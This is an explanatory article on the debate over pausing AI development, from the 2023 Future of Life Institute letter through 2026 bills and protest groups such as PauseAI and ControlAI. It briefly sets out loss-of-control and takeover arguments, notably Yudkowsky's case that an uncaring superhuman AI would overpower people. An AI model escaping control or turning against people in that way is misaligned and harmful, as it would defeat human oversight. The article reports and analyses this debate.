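# The Public Debate on Pausing AI Development

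## What do people mean by a pause on AI?

A pause on AI is a temporary halt to some part of AI development, usually the training of more capable models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Campaigners, legislators and heads of AI companies have since used "pause" and similar words for very different demands. These range from one company waiting two weeks before using a new model for a certain purpose to every country giving up a whole line of research, possibly for centuries.

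### Models, training and use

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since overtaken it. A rule against training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would therefore cover far more systems now than in 2023.

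Training is the computation that produces a model's abilities. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. They run enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and their computers change the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves and can add abilities. Both stages need compute (processing power), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Once the weights exist, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without further training.

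Most pause proposals would restrict training AI models but not using them. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt AI research in general or systems already on the market. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) give a practical reason for this distinction. Companies have openly released the weights of many models, and no government can stop people from running them. Governments could still prevent large modifications, so the draft agreement forbids post-training these older models with more than 10²³ FLOP. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, about what sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, can do in a week.

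The drafters would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but developers learn this for certain only after training it. A regulator can measure computation during training. The Future of Life Institute also treated the total computation used in training as a workable proxy for a model's power.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. It is still theoretical, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) points out, and people who want to prohibit it do not all define it the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) uses the word for systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie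 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, includes any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that only equals human ability would therefore meet the bill's definition but not the statement's.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code developers write line by line, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over to situations the tests left out. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

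Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes their successors more capable. Each generation could then shorten the time needed to develop the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had begun across the industry and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

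### Four questions for any proposal

Four questions are enough to tell the demands apart: what stops, who must stop, for how long, and what allows a restart.

On the first of these, it helps to keep four verbs separate.

- *Slowing*, or pacing, lowers the rate at which models become more capable while work continues. Amodei's pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For a concrete case, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones.
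- *Pausing* stops an activity that people expect to resume. A moratorium is a pause that a law or agreement imposes, often until somebody has met stated conditions.
- *Banning* prohibits one kind of system. A superintelligence ban leaves other AI work legal.
- *Shutting down* ends the development of advanced general AI with no date for its return. It is the extreme form of a long-run pause, a halt meant to last many years or decades, or one with no fixed end.

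A pause can also apply to data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed a list of other laws.

Proposals for a pause differ on who must stop, from one company to every state. Amodei proposes to begin with single companies, then include companies across the democracies, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The more parties a pause includes, the more it depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. Amodei suggests placing outside evaluators inside each company with the kind of access employees have.

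Many proposals set an exit condition instead of an end date, and the paused activity may resume only once that condition is met. The condition may be a new law or a judgement about safety, and someone has to make that judgement. The signatories of the 2025 statement would lift their prohibition after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but the text names no body to decide when either exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one solution, in which states would agree on a fixed period and set up a new organisation at its start to specify the conditions for safe development once the period was over. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

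The longest version in the table comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and research questions.

| Demand | Example | What stops | Who must stop | For how long | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month training pause | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with governments stepping in if they refuse | At least six months | The passage of time; companies were to use it to agree on safer methods |
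| Pacing | Amodei | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | One company first, then democracies, then other states | No set period | No restart needed; models wait for safety work and outside checks |
| Moratorium until safety rules exist | Sanders and Casar | Development of advanced AI | Developers under US law | Open-ended | A working federal agency with rules and a review process |
| Halt to data-centre construction | U.S. Senate bill | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Owners and builders in the US | Open-ended | Laws on product safety, workers, energy bills and the environment, plus an express end to the moratorium |
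| Superintelligence ban | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public support |
| Indefinite shutdown | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Advanced general AI; some narrow systems continue | All countries | Years, decades or centuries | Justified confidence that development will not cause catastrophe |

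A proposal can fit more than one row. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a temporary pause on the most advanced systems with a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The training and data-centre rows describe nearly opposite restrictions. A company under a training pause could keep installing chips, which might create a compute overhang, unused processing power that builds up during the pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A company under the data-centre moratorium could not add chips in new or upgraded centres, but it could keep training with the chips it already had.

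### One person, six answers

A doctor might think AI companies are moving too fast but oppose a full stop, because she wants the medical research that better models could bring.

Pacing suits her as it stands. She could go either way on the six-month pause, which stops one activity completely but is short, leaves existing models in use, and amounts to a modest delay when spread over several years. Her view of the moratorium until safety rules exist depends on how long the government would take to set up an agency and write the rules, which she cannot know. She might agree to it if that took one year, but if it took ten, the moratorium would be the full stop she opposes.

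The data-centre halt would restrain the growth of compute without ending training, which is roughly what she wants. But data centres also run models, so the halt could leave hospitals short of capacity. She can support a ban on superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute defines it, and the organisation's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, praises AI tools that help people flourish. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, the ban would also cover the research models she hopes for if they matched human ability across a broad range of tasks.

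She rejects the indefinite shutdown, but her reason is narrower than she might expect. The version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* keeps narrow AI systems for biology and medicine legal, so she would lose the general models.

Amodei holds a similar position in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the technology's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and a belief that companies can build it safely.

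### Why an argument for one demand may not support another

The data-centre campaign shows the problem most clearly. At a press conference in November 2026, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine objected that the centres raise costs, strain the electricity grid and pollute air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). These reasons to stop construction apply just as well to a centre that only runs old models, and they would weaken if operators found cheap, clean power. Such power would do nothing for people who fear losing control of AI. Yet *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the same halt as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill's supporters can want quite different things from it, and they might split if Congress dealt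 with energy bills and left the review of AI products for later.

Arguments for a pause also differ in how long a pause they support. Amodei argues for slowing down because current models are worth studying, and an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This supports a delay of a year or two, not decades. Amodei thinks it gave little reason to pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never permit the training of such systems. If alignment is unsolvable, a six-month pause would achieve very little.

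The strength of an objection also depends on the kind of pause proposed. One common objection is that other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that six months is too short for that, but this reply gets weaker as the proposed pause gets longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly says that a short pause in the US alone could work because most frontier development happens there, but that a long one needs worldwide enforcement. The objection that a halt would forgo AI's benefits counts heavily against a shutdown, but much less against a ban that leaves most AI work legal.

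People can also agree on what should slow down but disagree about who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. Casar told reporters that some in the industry resist a compulsory pause in the US unless other countries agree to one.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

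- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founds PauseAI in the Netherlands.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes the *Statement on Superintelligence*.
- 25 March 2026: Sanders introduces the data-centre moratorium bill in the US Senate.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; other AI company leaders join the call, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).
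- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 17 November 2026: A group of current and incoming House Democrats urges Congress to pass the data-centre moratorium.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

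## How did a pause become a public question in 2023?

The idea that people should give up a dangerous line of research is much older than ChatGPT. In the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) argued for restraining robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule). Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and John Markoff (2000) reported the essay as a break with a usually self-satisfied industry.

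Joy worried most about self-replication. A nuclear bomb explodes once, and building it takes rare materials. An engineered organism or a robot that can copy itself might need little more than knowledge, so a small group or a single accident could do damage that used to require a state. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He considered leaving Earth, or building shields against each technology, but thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

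Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy. He admitted that verification would be harder this time. In 1945 instruments could detect the radioactivity from atomic tests, and governments could keep the military work in national laboratories. The new technologies belonged mostly to companies, so inspectors would have to examine trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to report their own employers.

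Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies Bill Joy had warned about were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. People still argue about whether a technology can be stopped and whether anyone could verify that it had been. But Joy set no date and singled out no company, so nobody in particular had to agree or refuse.

Fifteen years later, concern about AI had grown, but the request was milder. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatures for a 2015 letter on research priorities. The signatories assumed steady progress in AI and asked for research on how to gain the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls, but did not ask anyone to stop.

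### Why specialists had avoided the idea

Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) three months before the pause letter. She tried to explain why people who feared that AI might kill everyone so rarely discussed slowing it down. In her caricature, specialists spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI and then give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous kind instead, they dismiss the idea because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought they were far more ambitious about designing good AI than about stopping dangerous AI.

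She collected their reasons. The writer Scott Alexander said that a slowdown would hold back the United States and the most careful companies while reckless ones went ahead, that worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and that campaigning against AI companies would offend friends inside them whose goodwill mattered for safety. Others told her that a delay would gain only a few years, or that safety research is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive.

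Grace suspected other motives too. People who expected AI to bring very long lives did not want to die shortly before it came, and technology enthusiasts disliked siding with the Luddites. She thought the phrase "slow down AI" also brought sabotage or terrorism to mind, when it could just as well mean asking companies to agree on when to hold back a model. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

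She answered that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. She pointed to nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering, and to American regulators who banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also doubted that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

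These cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but some do little to show that it is wise. The vaccine ban, for example, may have led to many deaths. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to think about the idea before rejecting it.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, publicly asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2015, the institute had asked only for research.

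OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter, so the threshold affected only the few companies able to train a more powerful system. The threshold was easy to explain to newspaper readers but less useful to regulators, because the letter didn't say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful".

During the six-month pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to reach in half a year, especially for companies racing each other. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider work on governance would take longer than six months, and hoped a pause would help gather the political will for it.

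The letter also included the principle, with no date attached, that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. A person could sign because they took this principle literally and supported a pause of even ten years, or because they wanted only the six-month break. Readers could not tell which from the signature alone.

The institute first wanted companies to pause voluntarily. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If that could not happen quickly, it said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", but it did not specify which governments or under what law. Separately, it called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

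The institute's letter gave its reasons as four questions. Should we let machines flood the news with propaganda? Should we automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? A reader could worry about any one of these and ignore the rest. The institute also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making these decisions. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute replied that this point had arrived.

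The institute cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as precedents. It later added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) after a halt to the experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the DNA researchers had stopped their own work, while most of the letter's signers were asking others to stop.

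### Who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter and consulted AI experts including Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not on the institute's list of leading signatories.

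The pause letter gained signatures quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 two days later. By 5 May there were 27,565, but growth then slowed sharply. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 31,810 signatures for the letter and 134,015 for its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

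Some early signatures were fake. According to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the institute's Anthony Aguirre confirmed that the signatures of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were fake. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also reported fake signatures from Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. The institute blamed people who had shared the text before its planned release, and tightened its checks. Reuters found four experts who were unhappy that the institute had cited their research. Some critics thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing.

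### What the signatories wanted

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to 143 people, mainly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected to their university. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, from retired academics to company heads.

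Almost nobody who signed the letter had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected a pause, and he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

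They did agree that AI companies were moving too fast. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave these companies "some cover" and that they had probably slowed a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Others meant the letter for governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures wouldn't change anything, but that regulators might. Several mostly wanted the public to pay attention.

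They feared misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. James Koppel, at the extreme, thought nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

The study interviewed only 37 of the thousands of people who signed, too few to represent them all, and it left out experts who refused to sign. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that companies were not stopping, so some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. Even so, their answers are a good reason not to count every signature as a vote for a pause. Many of them wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development, which the demand for a pause succeeded in doing.

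### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, and he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He explained why in TIME on 29 March. A six-month moratorium would be better than none, he wrote, but it would not solve the problem. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The danger comes when AI is smarter than people. A company might pass that point without noticing.
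2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings. It may be possible in principle, but the science does not exist yet.
3. A superhuman AI that does not care about people would use the matter they are made of for something else, and people would lose any fight against it.
4. Researchers normally learn from failed attempts. Here the first serious failure would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.
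5. It took more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023. Making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.
6. Many researchers are frightened but expect others to continue if they quit, so the rest of humanity has to step in.

If all six steps are right, a six-month pause is far too short. That conclusion depends heavily on the fourth step. Someone who expects early failures to be small enough to survive and study can hope to learn from them, and has less reason to halt everything for decades. The third step also matters, because Yudkowsky treated extinction as the obvious outcome, not a remote risk.

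He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and set a ceiling on the computing power used for training. They would lower the ceiling over the years, since better methods let developers get the same results with less computing power. He might have allowed AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped that exception if it complicated matters.

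The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. The essay came up at a White House press briefing.

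Some readers accused him of calling for violence, and others thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He answered both in notes over the next two days. To those who accused him of calling for violence, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been honest about the force his proposal could require. He said critics were free to argue that the proposal was not worth it. To those who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes, he said he had meant that countries should be ready to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He opposed using nuclear weapons first.

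He conceded to his critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that threatened outsiders would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

The clarification corrects a misreading, but the proposal still involves a risk of nuclear war. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is without the moratorium. Yudkowsky thought it was close to certain. Someone who put the chance at 2% might still want a treaty, but would have to weigh that 2% against the chance that a strike on a nuclear power leads to nuclear war.

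### A sentence that company heads could sign

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Bengio signed both documents. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, was first on the list of signatories.

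The company heads could accept the new statement because it required nothing of anyone. It set no deadline or threshold and did not criticize "unelected tech leaders". A chief executive who signed the March letter would have been promising to stop training the company's next model, perhaps while competitors carried on. Altman had complained in April that the March letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but that objection did not apply to the new statement, which proposed no policy.

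Altman and Hassabis had already acknowledged the risks in press interviews, which the March letter cited, so the heads of the companies did not have to change their minds. The center wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the worst dangers seriously. It asked signatories to confirm their work email addresses, which made false names less likely.

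The sentence could win such wide agreement because it didn't specify any policy. A signer could want to shut down every large AI project, or could want their own company to build superhuman AI first because they trusted it more than the others. But anyone who raised the danger of extinction could now point out that the people building the technology had acknowledged it in writing.

### Six months later

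By September 2023 the six months were over and no major AI company had paused. Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI had not promised to hold off and could begin whenever it was ready, though a gap between training runs can look like a pause from outside.

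The subject had become much more respectable. Axios credited the letter with helping to normalize expressing deep fears about AI. Voters were telling pollsters about their own fears, specialists were debating a pause online, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. The British government was preparing a November summit on frontier AI.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and would have worried many people even without the letter. Some of the regulation was already under way, including the European Union's AI Act, which the institute had supported before it asked for a pause. The letter's clearest contribution was probably to give journalists a simple question they could ask anybody, which was whether the companies should stop for six months.

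Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was by then talking about "slowing down". He thought the British summit was the best hope for that and wanted China to play a leading part. Chatbots in China needed official approval before release, which he took as proof that governments can delay AI when they want to. He called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024.

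Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, called the letter "virtue signaling" by people who acted as if they alone cared about humanity. He believed it had damaged the campaign's credibility with AI developers. The campaign needed that credibility because it had asked those developers to stop voluntarily.

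## Who campaigns for a pause, and how?

By late 2026, at least eight organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, were campaigning for a pause, a ban or more public control of AI. They range from an institute that has received hundreds of millions of dollars to chapters that depend on a few volunteers working in the evenings. Some brief legislators in private, and others block the entrances of AI companies.

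### The Future of Life Institute

Physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. Elon Musk funded its first research grants with $10 million in 2015. In 2021 it received about $665 million in cryptocurrency, far more than the street protest groups can raise. The institute makes grants, lobbies governments and buys advertising, but it is best known for publishing public statements for other people to sign.

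The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably. Scientific consensus alone would not end the ban. The requirement for public support gives people with non-technical objections a reason to sign. They might include a priest who thinks machines should not replace people or a union member who expects to lose work.

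The demand is easier on the companies than the 2023 letter because they could continue this year's training runs unless those would produce a superintelligence, but it is harder on them because the ban has no end date. When the statement came out, Anthony Aguirre of the institute thought superintelligence might be only one or two years away.

The people on the list seldom agree in public. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also signed. The list has roughly 134,000 signatures, about four times the 2023 letter's total.

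In March 2026 the institute organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which combines a ban on superintelligence with more familiar demands, such as safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders backed it, and more than a million people had signed by September. Some may have signed because of what chatbots do to children and given little thought to superintelligence, so the larger number is weaker evidence of support for a ban.

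### PauseAI

PauseAI wants a binding treaty to halt training of the most powerful general AI systems. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would decide when training could resume. PauseAI's British chapter also proposes letting any sufficiently large group of countries veto the use of a superhuman AI. The veto would protect countries that fear missing out on the benefits, and would let democracies block a system that a dictatorship meant to use against its own people.

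Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI. In May 2023, the group's first month, members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) recorded protests in several countries on 21 October and another planned for the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Campaign for AI Safety, a separate small group, was paying for billboards in London at the time. In May 2024, before the next summit, in Seoul, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries.

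PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years, with groups in more than 15 countries. Its *Legal Information* lists donations, grants and merchandise as its sources of income. The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI dates from February 2024, and its board members are unpaid. PauseAI has counted more than 2,000 members on its Discord server, an online chat forum, and more than 100 volunteers. In 2026 its leaders warned that it would run out of money in October.

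National chapters are separate legal bodies that raise their own funds, and PauseAI US is fully independent of the rest. PauseAI US divides its work between building a grassroots movement and lobbying lawmakers. Volunteers learn both at conferences called PauseCon. A participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Local organisers there shared tactics such as talking to festival crowds and repeatedly contacting the same representative.

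The theory behind this is that a legislator may believe most of what an expert tells her and still do nothing, because none of her voters mention the subject and opposing the AI industry would have drawbacks for her. At a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI's leaders see supplying that support as their job and leave most treaty drafting to others.

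The British chapter has published the most detail about how this works in practice. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by its organiser, the chapter costs about £100,000 a year. Around 20 volunteers give it more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 will fairly reliably turn up when asked. With that, it has done the following:

- In August 2025 it published an open letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release.
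- In October 2025 it showed a documentary in Parliament about a failed California AI bill. Two MPs and one member of the House of Lords came, with four or five staff.
- In December 2025 it helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. The organiser believes three MPs used its notes.
- One of those MPs, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of its amendments to a cybersecurity bill.

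A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, although Google could have had other reasons. The amendment falls far short of a pause, but it is the clearest result because an MP put the campaigners' text before Parliament.

Campaigning has taken over some volunteers' lives. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She had hoped to find a way to extend human life. Now she hands out leaflets and gives talks for PauseAI, and cries about it a few times a week.

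### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI mainly lobbies legislators. The group was campaigning in London by autumn 2023, and its backers include Jaan Tallinn. Its staff explain the danger of superintelligence to members of parliament one at a time, suggest what a law could contain, and ask them to publicly support binding rules. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so.

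In September 2026, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Politicians risk less by backing such safeguards than by supporting a pause, because an MP can want binding rules on the most powerful systems and still expect companies to go on building them. But a list of names makes it easier for other MPs to sign, and it puts some pressure on ministers to respond.

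ControlAI and PauseAI use different methods, but they need each other. A briefing gives a politician something specific to support, and letters from voters make supporting it politically safer.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and walkouts

Stop AI, which emerged in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, wants a permanent end to the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability. Its members practise civil disobedience and have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, accepting the risk of arrest. PauseAI protests only by legal means. PauseAI UK describes its commitment to non-violence as absolute. It tries to sound more measured than a typical protest group because it wants to recruit people who have never been on a march.

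Two hunger strikes began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, who had made the documentary about the California bill, began the other strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to commit publicly to halting work on frontier models if the other major companies did the same.

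Asking a company to promise to stop once every other company has made the same promise is a much smaller request than Reichstadter's. A company can accept it without falling behind, but the promise might never take effect. Neither company agreed to stop. A hunger strike can still get a subject into the news with only one or two people, which suited a movement that could not yet draw large crowds.

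Climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal law, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 20 October it organised a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that Congress and the public could set rules first. Their signs in San Francisco included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", neither of which mentions extinction.

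An organiser from Stop the AI Race, which also campaigns through rallies, spoke at the San Francisco event. So speakers from the older campaign about losing control of AI and the newer one about the power of AI companies now appear at the same events in America as well as in Britain.

### Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion

Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, started Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the group as an attempt to build a popular movement. The group's main demand is for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how companies may develop AI. Climate campaigners have asked for such assemblies for years, mostly with little success.

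Pull The Plug's complaints are mostly about what AI does now. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage, the spread of data centres and the theft of copyrighted work. It says the harm falls hardest on women, racialised people and trans people. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight, and does not mention extinction.

Extinction Rebellion has supported the marches. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who marched in February wrote that the placards were not anti-technology and that the marchers "were asking for a pause". She described herself as a mother and creative worker who relies on technology for her job.

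### How many people turn up

Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Joseph Miller, who directs the chapter, joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. A London protest in the summer of 2025 still drew only a few dozen people.

The first large march took place on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI, Pull the Plug and other groups walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google around King's Cross. PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 people at its peak. PauseAI also gave a figure of about 300, though its organiser admitted that by then nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote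 of "thousands", which is not credible given the other counts.

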